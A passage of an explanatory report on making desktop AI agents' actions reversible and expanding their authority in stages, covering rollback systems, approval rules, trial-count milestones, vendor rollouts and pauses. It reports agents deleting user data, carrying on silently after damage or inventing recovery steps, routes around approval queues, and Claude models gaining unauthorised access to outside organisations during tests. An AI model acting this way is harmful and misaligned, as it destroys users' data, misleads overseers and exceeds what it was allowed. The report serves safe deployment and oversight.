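Even closing a browser tab can be irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts in web forms, closed the tabs without saving and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text from a rich-text editor.

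Compensating for an action leaves the original event in place and adds another to make up for it, such as a refund or a correction. Programmers have a standard method for this called a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to 1987. Each step of a job has a matching compensating step. If the job fails, the program runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order. A desktop agent therefore needs a log of which steps ran. The log is not enough by itself, because if the agent cancelled a subscription, for example, the company may not offer the old price again.

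Containment keeps the agent's effects inside something disposable, such as a virtual machine or a copy of the user's folder. If the agent damages the copy, the operator can discard it, but that doesn't undo any emails already sent.

Deferral delays an action so that it can still be cancelled, which is not strictly the same as undoing it. The agent can save an email as a draft, or the mail program can wait ten minutes before sending it. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, can roll back local changes but treats messages and network requests as effects that a program must delay, audit or compensate for. For email, deferral is usually the best of the four because the message hasn't reached anyone yet.

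One job may need several of these methods. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), an agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but cannot take back the confirmation email. The paper's transaction system can hold an irreversible action like this until the rest of the job is ready to go through. An agent without this software can get some of the same benefit by sending the email only after both bookings have succeeded.

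### Rollback systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it surveys, but researchers built several rollback systems in 2026. The most useful for ordinary files may be YoloFS, which Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It places a layer between the agent and the computer's real files:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores every resulting change in a separate staging area.
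2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent returns to an earlier snapshot and tries another way.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a formatting tool deleted two documents and rewrote two source files, so Claude went back and read the tool's script. In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, an installation script replaced the user's settings, and Claude considered the new ones safe. The user could still have rejected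 the change, but only by spotting it in the review.

YoloFS kept reading and writing speeds within about 2% of the ordinary Linux file system. On 112 routine file tasks, it reduced the number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate. The damage tests used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, where unexpected changes are easy to see. YoloFS covers only commands that run inside it. If an agent clicked "Delete" in a program that the user had opened separately, YoloFS would not stage the deletion.

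Some systems restore the agent's working context as well as the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what went wrong, and continue from there. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting from scratch with notes on earlier failures reached 78.0%, so retrying with better information accounted for much of the gain.

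Restoring the agent's context but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. The agent no longer remembered changes that were still in the files. In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% for carrying on. An automatic checker also told these agents each time which requirement they had failed, help that a desktop agent often lacks.

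Frequent snapshots don't have to slow an agent much. *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot after every tool call, which added 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks, while full snapshots added 20%. *TClone* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a live desktop with its open programs. An agent can try something in a copy of the workspace, and the system can then merge or discard the result. In their test, tasks finished 1.9 times faster with TClone than with KVM virtual machines.

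In *PrecogUI* (2026), an agent working through a graphical interface needed to recover in 12 to 19% of long test runs and resumed successfully in about 70 to 73% of those. This recovery is useful when the agent loses its place in the interface, but the paper does not claim that it can undo effects outside the test environment.

### What a snapshot cannot recover

A snapshot can restore only the state it recorded. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's working folder, but it does not cover network requests, changes at an outside service or programs running elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file "does not retract a release". If an agent has posted a password online, restoring yesterday's files does not delete the copies other people have made. The user has to change the password, which limits the damage but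 does not make the old password secret again.

Rewinding can even lead an agent to repeat an outside effect. Suppose an agent emails an accountant at 10:00 and then returns to a checkpoint from 9:55. Its restored context doesn't include the email, so the agent may send it again. In AgentRewind, the agent's note to itself prevents this only if the note mentions the email. A separate log of outside effects that rewinding doesn't erase is more reliable.

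Restoring a full snapshot can also destroy good work. If the agent edits a report at ten and the user corrects another paragraph at eleven, restoring the nine o'clock version removes both changes. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this in 300 tasks where an agent had to undo one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Saving and restoring only the parts that the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part.

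Waghmare and Sufi found a similar limit with text files. A program could remove the agent's edit and keep the user's by comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version, as long as the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve, which is slower but safer than choosing a version automatically.

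### Four hard cases

If an agent deletes a contract from a synced folder, the contract also disappears from the user's phone and a colleague's laptop. How long it can be recovered then depends more on the sync service's retention period than on the trash on the user's computer. If the service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the user is allowed to restore them, the deletion is reversible for 30 days. But the colleague may meanwhile have told a client that no contract exists, and restoring the file does not correct what the client was told. The colleague also needs a way to ask for the file back that doesn't require access to the agent.

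Recalling an email after someone has read it removes the message but not what the reader learned. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensatable because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. Under the definition, both can be right, depending on which effect of the email matters. A correction fixes the effect of a wrong meeting time, but nothing can undo the disclosure of a colleague's salary.

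When an agent views a private message, every file stays the same, but the model has seen the message. If that is the effect that matters, the action is irreversible from the first screenshot, even though *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades actions by how hard they are to undo, marks reading as "n/a". The operator then has to prevent the viewing or limit what can follow from it.

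One way to limit data leaks is to require approval for any action that could send data out once the agent has read something, unless every destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi tested this rule on recorded sessions. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. It added nine approval prompts to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in harmless sessions. The sessions came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the whole improvement depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak.

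Moving a file to the trash is reversible, and emptying a trash folder that contains only junk does no harm, but doing one after the other destroys the file. A program that checks each action separately could approve both. It should also check whether an action removes the means of undoing an earlier one. By that test, emptying the trash is as serious as permanently deleting everything in it, including files that the user put there. Deleting backups or clearing a document's version history is serious for the same reason.

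### When agents destroyed data

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, nearly all from programming tools. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a terminal, that character stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. In another, a user of the Cursor programming tool turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

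Among the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to repair, for example by retrieving files from the Git version-control system. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring backups. The user permanently lost some of the data in 17% and all of it in 23%. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a quick recovery, so these shares probably exaggerate how often ordinary mistakes are permanent. In these cases, version history and backups, which most of the users had to arrange themselves, often determined whether the data could be recovered.

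Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out only later, so an undo period of a few hours would be too short for some of them. Users also couldn't rely on agents to tell them about the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and one agent invented recovery steps.

In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the outcome depended on the recovery method. An agent repairing an astronomy software library had to leave six deliberately damaged files unchanged, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the files, but their contents did not match the originals. Agents that started again got the originals back each time but lost the finished repairs, and none of 26 attempts completed the job. An agent that returned to the moment just before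 the mistake kept the repairs, recovered the files and finished the job.

Backups help only if an accident that destroys the original data cannot destroy them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. An operator should keep at least one backup in an account that the agent cannot use.

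### Cleaning up a folder in two ways

The earlier request to clean up a folder involved 212 files to sort by year and 38 apparent duplicates to remove. In the simpler design, the agent moves the 212 files and permanently deletes the 38. On day 12, the user discovers that one of the deleted files was the signed copy of a lease, which can only be recovered from a backup. If the user also dislikes the new folders, they have to work out where each of the 212 files used to be.

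In the safer design, the agent moves the 38 files to a holding folder. Before each move, the surrounding program records the old location, the new location, the time and a fingerprint of the file's contents. It keeps the files and the record for 30 days. To undo the clean-up, the program works backwards through the record:

1. It checks that the file is still where the record places it.
2. It compares the fingerprint. If someone has edited or replaced the file, it asks the user before moving it.
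3. It moves the file back if the old location is free. If another file now has that name, it keeps both and tells the user.

| | Delete the duplicates | Move them and keep a record |
|---|---|---|
| Who can undo a mistake | Whoever controls a backup | The user |
| Cost of getting the lease back | Finding and searching a backup | About a minute |
| Deadline | When the backup expires | Day 30 |
| Old folder layout | The user rebuilds it by hand | The program rebuilds it |
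| Disk space | Free at once | Free after 30 days |

The safer design preserves the user's own edits because the program moves the current file instead of restoring an old copy. But it does not suit someone who needs disk space today or wants an old medical letter gone. Those users should be able to approve a permanent deletion.

The agent must not have permission to empty the holding folder or change the record, or one wrong command could remove both the files and the means of restoring them. The deletion on day 30 is irreversible, so the program should send the user a list of the files a few days before. Thirty days is also too short for some files, since someone who opens their tax records once a year may not notice for ten months that one is missing.

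### Actions that always need approval

As an agent builds a good record, the operator can let it do more without asking, though some actions may still need a person's approval at every stage. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each kind of action, while always requiring a minimum set of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi likewise recommend that agents never take irreversible actions on their own.

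An agent with a good record should still need approval for actions that can't be undone, mainly because approval settles what the user wants. Even if an agent has sent a thousand letters correctly, the user's agreement to let their insurer see a particular diagnosis can't be inferred from that record. A second reason is that a good record makes a mistake less likely but no easier to repair. This reason is weaker, because a person who approves out of habit may not catch the mistake either.

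For a desktop agent, a reasonable permanent list would include:

- Removing a means of recovery, such as backups, version history or the contents of the trash.
- Spending more than an agreed amount, or accepting a contract.
- Publishing private data or sending it to a new recipient.
- Changing passwords, sharing settings or the agent's own permissions.
- Giving rights to another agent, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* places at the top of its twelve classes because it amplifies what agents can do.

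No list of blocked actions can be complete. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent blocked from using the delete command `rm` can get the same result with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. On a desktop, it can also delete files with a click. Two agents can also do together what neither is allowed to do alone. For example, one might tidy a folder by moving files to the trash, and another might then empty the trash to free disk space, which deletes the files permanently.

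The list of dangerous actions works better if it names effects instead of commands. YoloFS attaches its rules to files and folders, so a rule against reading a password file applies whichever command the agent tries. These rules cover only files, so the list will still miss some dangerous actions on a desktop.

An operator can require approval for any action that the system does not recognise, so that a gap in its list of known actions leads to an unnecessary prompt instead of a loss. The danger is that people who see a prompt in most jobs may soon stop reading them. Under the stricter rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested, which also requires approval for actions that are compensable or hard to recover, only 119 of 770 successful harmless jobs would have finished without a prompt. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people far less often if Anthropic's estimate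 of 0.8% holds for desktop work.

Developers can also shorten the list of actions that need approval by making some of them reversible. If deleted files go to a holding folder first, for example, the agent can clear duplicates every day without asking, and the user only has to approve emptying the folder early.

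## Stages and milestones: what earns the next expansion

Most of the receipts agent's tasks are not on the list of actions that always need approval. Copying figures, filing receipts and submitting small claims could each move over time from "ask every time" to "go ahead", and the operator needs a rule for deciding when.

In one stage of the receipts job, three employees might use the agent until the end of June, only to fill in rows in a copy of the expenses spreadsheet. A milestone is the evidence required before the next stage begins, such as 300 receipts copied with every amount correct.

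A milestone depends on how well the agent works, so a launch date is not one. If an employer plans to give the agent to the whole accounts department after it handles 300 receipts correctly, a run of wrong amounts will delay the expansion, whereas a September launch date would arrive regardless.

It also helps to widen only one of the three at a time. Suppose ten new employees start using the agent in the same week that it moves from the copy to the live spreadsheet, and rows then go missing. Nobody will know whether the new requests or the new file caused the loss.

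### Five stages for the receipts job

The code-hosting service GitHub publishes a ladder for workflows that act on software projects. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a workflow starts by only reporting. It then previews the changes it would make, makes them on a disposable copy if a preview is not enough, and finally writes to the live project. A desktop agent needs one more step before the last, in which it works on the real files but a person approves each change and can still undo it:

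1. Observe: the agent reads the month's receipts and the spreadsheet and reports what it found. It cannot click or type in either.
2. Propose: the agent drafts each row, and the employee enters it.
3. Act in a sandbox: the agent fills in a copy of the spreadsheet inside a virtual machine.
4. Act reversibly with approval: the agent fills in the real spreadsheet, which keeps its version history, after the employee approves each batch.
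5. Act unattended within limits: the agent fills in rows by itself and submits claims under €50, up to 20 a month.

Proposals test the agent's judgement, and the sandbox tests whether it can carry out a good decision. GitHub treats the sandbox as optional when the main risk is bad judgement. A desktop agent should always go through it, because it can propose the right action and still click the wrong button.

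The proposals are useful as evidence only if the operator saves each one when the agent makes it. GitHub advises against reconstructing them from logs, and recommends recording who made each later correction. If an employee changes an amount, the correction counts against the agent if it misread the receipt, but not if the shop gave a refund the next day.

| Stage | Evidence before it begins | Who signs | What sends the agent back |
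|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A list of the files and accounts the agent will see | The administrator and the owner of the data | It opens anything outside the list |
| Propose | 300 receipts read with no wrong amount | The employee who files the claims | More than 1 proposal in 100 needs correcting |
| Act in a sandbox | 300 proposed rows that the employee entered unchanged | The administrator, after checking that the sandbox is closed | It changes a cell that it did not propose to change |
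| Act reversibly with approval | 300 rows filled in on the copy, with no side effects | The accounts manager, who owns the spreadsheet | A mistake takes longer to undo than agreed, or the employee approves a planted error |
| Act unattended within limits | 300 approved rows that were still right a month later, and 300 correct draft claims | The head of finance, whose budget bears the loss | A claim goes to the wrong place, or the model changes |

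The operator should write down the triggers in the last column before the stage starts, because after a failure it is easy to find a reason not to count it. If the agent gets an amount wrong, the operator may move it back one stage. If it opens the payroll file, the operator should stop it altogether, since the mistake may lie in the environment and would then affect every stage.

An operator's approval means little if a refusal does not stop the agent. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions for human approval, but an audit then found ways around it, including some scripts that carried on when a component was missing. An operator can test for this by deliberately refusing an action and checking that the agent stops. Jarmak also suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect and how they would roll it back, before showing them the answer. An accounts manager who doesn't know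 how to restore yesterday's spreadsheet is not ready to sign off on the fourth stage.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a similar ladder in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. Its four stages run from agents that only recommend to agents that act alone within audited limits, and each move depends on demonstrated rather than assumed reliability. But they illustrate the idea with an email agent that they did not evaluate, GitHub offers guidance without results, and Jarmak's rule for widening authority rests on one practitioner's article and one controlled study. Nobody has yet shown by experiment that operators who expand agents' authority in stages suffer fewer losses, so the case for doing so is mostly that each stage produces evidence needed for the next.

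Working through the stages also takes time, and a person with a dozen receipts a month would need about two years to collect 300. For home use, it may be enough to watch the agent for an evening, have it work on a copy for a month and continue to click "Submit" oneself.

### How many clean trials a milestone needs

The 300 in the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose the agent gets an action wrong with probability p each time, and one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of n correct attempts in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

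(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 300 independent trials, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. After twelve of one employee's monthly claims without a mistake, the 95% upper bound is still 22%, so a year of such claims is weak evidence of reliability.

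| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Actions to observe if 0.8% are of the relevant kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 37,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,750,000 |

The last column uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. An operator who waits for 3,000 such actions to come up in ordinary work has to observe 3,000 / 0.008 = 375,000 actions. If one expense claim takes 150 actions, that is 2,500 claims. A company with 50 employees who each file one claim a month would need just over four years. Even if 5% of actions in desktop work were irreversible, the operator would have to observe 60,000 actions.

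A single failure raises the number of trials needed. With one failure in n trials, the same method gives an upper limit of about 4.7/n, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials. If the developer changes the agent to fix the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of the mistakes, a record that looks clean limits the failure rate to about 3/(n × d). The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 3,000 approvals without an objection would rule out only a failure rate above 0.7%, and an operator would need about 22,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Checking a few hundred results properly takes far less work than collecting thousands of hurried approvals.

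An approval rate is a poor milestone. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of its prompts, so it would meet that threshold regardless of the quality of its work. An approval rate is also imprecise when the sample is small. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100% for the smaller sample and from about 82% to 95% for the larger.

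Jarmak recommends recording three things for each kind of action: how often people approve it, how often they change it before approving, and whether the result was right. If an employee corrects the cost centre on every claim before approving it, the agent has a perfect approval rate but would make the same mistake every time if it worked alone. The operator also has to define "right" for each action. An expense claim is right if the accounts department accepted it and paid the correct amount, which may take weeks to find out. Claims still awaiting payment should not count as clean trials yet.

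Trials must also differ from one another. Three thousand receipts from one taxi firm are closer to one trial repeated than to 3,000 separate trials. Tests on honest receipts, however many, can't put an upper limit on how often prompt injection in a malicious receipt would succeed, because an attacker chooses the text most likely to work. The milestone for that risk has to be a test in which people deliberately attack the agent.

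An operator may be able to get the evidence in less than four years. In a sandbox, the agent can practise only the step that matters, such as pressing "Submit" on a mock expenses site, so 3,000 trials take 3,000 submissions rather than 375,000 actions. The results depend on how closely the mock site resembles the real one. A developer can also pool data from many users. More than 3 million developers a week used Codex in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). If each of them triggered one action a week, OpenAI would pass 375,000 actions in under a day. But OpenAI usually can't tell whether an expense claim had the right cost centre, so it can count crashes and complaints more easily than mistakes that nobody reports.

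Limits on what an agent may do can partly substitute for evidence that it is reliable. After 300 correct draft claims, a failure rate of 1% is still possible. If the agent may submit 20 claims a month of under €50 each, that rate would cost at most €10 a month on average, and even if every claim were wrong, the loss could not exceed €1,000 a month. The cap doesn't limit non-financial harm, such as a medical receipt going to the wrong person.

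For some actions, no realistic amount of waiting or testing will justify letting an agent proceed without approval. Jarmak concludes that if a failure is both rare and severe, an agent may never earn wider authority from its local record, even when every outcome so far was good. Such actions should always require operator approval.

### Old records and new rights

Suppose the agent has copied 3,000 amounts correctly and the operator wants to let it email the claims. The operator can learn almost nothing from that record about how the agent would handle email, because it has not yet chosen a recipient, attached a file or replied to a stranger. Jarmak gives a similar example from software operations, where hundreds of clean restarts of a service do not show that an agent can safely replace the service's passwords. Another restart usually fixes a bad one, but a bad password change may lock out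 the people who would repair it.

Each kind of action therefore needs its own sequence of stages. The same agent could copy figures unattended, submit claims with approval and only propose emails. This takes more record-keeping than a single trust level for the whole agent, but with a single level, a few bad actions could go unnoticed among thousands of easy ones.

Some evidence does carry over. An agent has to read the amount correctly whether it is filling in a row or writing an email, so the operator need not test that again and can focus the new trials on what changed. A new mailbox also brings in text from strangers, and a new application can combine with the old ones in ways that neither record covers, as in the salary example with a mail program and a browser. The operator should therefore repeat the attack tests with all of the agent's rights, not just the new one.

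Adding users differs from other expansions because it changes the agent's instructions but not its rights. Three careful volunteers may write "file these twelve receipts in the March tab", while the next thirty colleagues may write "sort out my expenses". The employer can easily check how the agent handles the new group's requests by collecting some and running them at the propose stage first.

### When the model changes

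A record applies to only one version of the agent. Jarmak argues that changing the model, its standing instructions or the surrounding program reopens the question the record was supposed to settle. This is inconvenient because models change quickly. OpenAI replaced the model behind its Operator agent about four months after launch, so an operator who wanted to observe 375,000 actions before the change would have needed more than 3,000 a day.

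OpenAI took some care with that replacement. It reran its safety tests and gave the new model extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Although the new model was a better programmer than the old one, OpenAI did not give it a coding environment or a terminal. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API stayed on the old version, so their records remained valid.

A company can follow the same pattern with the receipts agent:

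1. Keep the old version on live work, if the developer allows it.
2. Run both versions in the sandbox on the same saved jobs.
3. Have a person examine every job on which they differ, and a sample of those on which they agree.
4. Give the new version its reversible rights, but require approval again for submissions until it has its own clean record.

Step 3 saves most of the review time, because only 15 of 300 pairs may differ. Checking a sample of the matching pairs can catch mistakes that both versions make. The company should also look for tasks that only the new version can finish, since it may not have set rules for them.

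This procedure can delay an improvement. OpenAI's replacement model did better than its predecessor on confirmations and unnecessary refusals, so an operator who kept the old one would have been worse off. If the old version has a known weakness, a company might reasonably switch at once and require approval for submissions again while it runs the comparison. If the developer switches everyone automatically, this is the only option, and it works only if the developer announces the change.

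### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google widened their releases

Developers also release computer use in steps, though the steps follow product launches more visibly than evidence.

| Step | Users | Environment | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, beta, October 2024 | Developers | Machines the developers supply | Whatever the developer's program allows |
| Anthropic, Chrome pilot, 2025 | A small group of subscribers | The user's own browser | Actions on websites |
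| Anthropic, March 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | The user's own Mac | Clicking and typing in approved applications |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The same plans | Windows added | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | US Pro subscribers | A separate browser | Actions on websites |
| OpenAI's Codex, April 2026 | Codex desktop users outside the EU and UK | The user's own Mac | Most applications, once approved |
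| OpenAI's Codex, 21 May 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Working while the Mac is locked |
| OpenAI's Codex, 29 May 2026 | Windows users added | Windows added | Much the same |
| OpenAI's dots, September 2026 | Pro and Business Premium subscribers | A cloud computer for each agent | Working around the clock in connected applications |
| Google's Gemini, November 2026 | Paying subscribers in the US | A background window on the user's Mac | Clicking, typing and scrolling |

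Anthropic's largest step was releasing the agent on the Mac, because this moved it onto the desktop where users keep their own files. Anthropic called the release a research preview, advised users to start with applications they trust and to avoid sensitive data, and said it was "sharing it early" to learn where the feature falls short. It did not say what it would have to learn before expanding further. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) suggested that Anthropic would probably have to address privacy, error rates and controllability before a broader rollout. The Windows version followed eleven days later. It was offered on the same plans, so the expansion was limited, but eleven days is little time to learn from mistakes that users may notice only weeks later.

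OpenAI started with a safer environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*, OpenAI planned to offer its 2025 agent to Plus, Team and Enterprise customers later, and then to build it into ChatGPT. This plan gave the order of expansion but not the conditions for it.

With Codex in April 2026, OpenAI expanded both the agent's environment and its rights beyond those of its first agent. OpenAI announced that Codex could use "all of the apps on your computer", but its documentation lists some limits. Codex can't operate terminal programs or itself, because doing so could let it bypass its security rules, and it can't approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. The user approves each application and can choose "Always allow", which turns one approval into a standing permission.

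Five weeks later, Codex could also work on a locked Mac, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Users can't watch the Mac's own screen in this mode, though it may be convenient. OpenAI tells users in its documentation to stay present when the agent deals with payments, passwords or account settings, which someone who assigns a job by phone from a train can't easily do. Expanding to locked Macs therefore required evidence about how Codex behaves when nobody is watching, which months of use with the owner at the desk would not have supplied. Codex reached Windows eight days after the locked-Mac feature, according to VibecodedThis' *OpenAI Codex Can Now See and Click Windows Apps* (2026).

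CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes dots as personal agents that can plan travel and handle other work tasks. They have broader permissions than earlier agents but return to a more contained environment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that each dot runs on its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 applications and works in the background with little oversight. Users choose the applications and can set rules for when a dot must ask. OpenAI sensibly limited this stage by allowing each user one dot at launch and planning a beta for companies whose administrators turn it on.

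Google expanded Gemini's abilities on the Mac in smaller steps. Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026) describes an app that launched in April, then gained Gemini Spark, which could read and sort files, and only in November gained control of the mouse and keyboard. Google also suggests low-stakes tasks, such as colour-grading photos and filling in forms for shipping quotes. For resale sites, it suggests having Gemini "stage" listings, which stops short of publishing them. According to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*, Google has announced no details of any further expansion.

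When they announced desktop control, none of the three companies stated what result justified the release or what result would justify the next one. OpenAI has published test results, such as the recall of its confirmations, but they don't serve as milestones without a pass mark, because readers can't tell what score would have stopped the launch. The companies may well have internal criteria, and they might have good reasons to keep some of them private, since an exact threshold could help attackers or lock a developer into a measure that turns out to be wrong.

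An operator has to decide whether to follow each expansion, and can't base that decision on a release date. Developers could publish the measure they used, the result and the kinds of failure that would make them withdraw the feature, without revealing how the tests work. Until they do, an operator should treat each new release as the developer's permission to begin at the first stage of deployment.

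### Pausing and restoring a stage

Stages limit harm only if someone can end them early, as OpenAI did in 2026 with a model built to work alone for long periods. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026).

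During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, and added a monitor that tracks a whole job instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored access, again for limited internal use, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

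The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a stage and return to it. It also shows why one of the stages should be a period of real use, since the earlier tests had missed the problem. But withdrawal was relatively easy here because OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the users' employer, so it could cut everyone off on its own. A company that withdraws a feature from paying customers would face complaints and lost revenue, and customers may have built their work around the feature.

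OpenAI also gives no figures for the replay and no score that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders can't judge whether restoring access was justified. Even if "a small set" of replays had no severe misses, the failure rate could still be quite high. With 30 replays, for example, the upper limit on that rate would be about 10% by the rule of three. OpenAI partly made up for this by keeping the restored access limited and continuing to monitor it.

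Anthropic's case went worse because the company didn't know which stage it was in. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking security tests in an environment that Anthropic believed was closed. It was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied it.

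The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and stopped all its security tests the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that a temporary halt in training followed.

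It took about three months to discover the need to stop, though stopping then took only a day. A trigger for stepping back works only if someone checks for it, and occasional checks might not have been enough. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, about one in 23,500, so someone who read a random sample of 3,000 would have had only a 12% chance of seeing even one. For a sandbox, a continuous check on outside connections is much more useful than a sample of transcripts, because any outside connection is a failure.

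Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by, among other measures, checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. The receipts job needs a smaller version of the route check. Before the third stage, the administrator can try to open an outside website and a colleague's folder from inside the virtual machine. If either opens, the agent isn't in a sandbox, and its results there don't count towards a milestone.

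Ending the tests did not undo the access to other people's systems. Anthropic could only tell the organisations and help them repair the damage, and by the end of July it was still trying to reach the third organisation. Withdrawing a stage prevents further harm but can't undo harm already done, so permission to take irreversible actions belongs in the last stage, when the operator has already practised stopping the agent.

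Stopping an agent on a desktop can take several steps. Closing its window may leave in place its macOS permissions, which last until someone removes them, as well as its "Always allow" list of applications and its saved logins. OpenAI also lets Codex schedule its own work and resume it days or weeks later, so an employee who thinks the trial ended on Friday could find new rows in the spreadsheet on Monday. Before the stage begins, the administrator should list everything that has to be turned off. They should also try the full shutdown once while the agent is still working on the copy.

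## The argument for small, reversible steps

Without experiments to settle the matter, the case for staged deployment rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Some failures appear only when people use an agent for real work.
2. A limited stage reveals these failures while they are still cheap.
3. Irreversible harm removes options that a delay would have preserved.
4. The harm that staging avoids is greater than the cost of the delay.

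An operator who accepts all four premises should start with small, reversible steps. But any of the premises can be false. For example, if a limited stage never triggers the failure that matters, the operator loses time and learns nothing useful.

### Failures that appear only in use

Iterative deployment means releasing a system to a limited group, watching what goes wrong and correcting it before adding users. After its model for long-running tasks misbehaved in limited internal use, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, so tests designed for short jobs could miss what it did over many hours.

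Desktops differ too much for a developer to reproduce them all. The accounts department's spreadsheet may have hidden columns, and a colleague may rename its tabs every January. Anthropic released Claude's desktop control early to learn from real use.

Both companies profit from early release, so their statements are not neutral evidence. OpenAI's experience still supports the claim that real use reveals failures that tests miss, but it can't show how many failures the limited stage also missed.

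Tests and limited use improve each other. OpenAI found that models which did better on the tests it built from observed failures also behaved more safely in later use. A critic could still object that developers should test harder instead of letting users discover the problems, which is fair when the users are paying customers who may not realise they are part of the experiment. This objection is a good reason to limit the harm from early mistakes and to tell users about them, but not to skip the limited stage.

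### The value of keeping options open

Economists first studied the value of delay in decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If planners expect to learn more about a forest's value, leaving it standing has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, because they can still decide either way.

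The same reasoning applies to a permanent deletion. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old mailboxes, which would save €30 a month in storage. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for the mail next month, and not having it would leave the company €400 worse off in that month. The company has three choices over the two months:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
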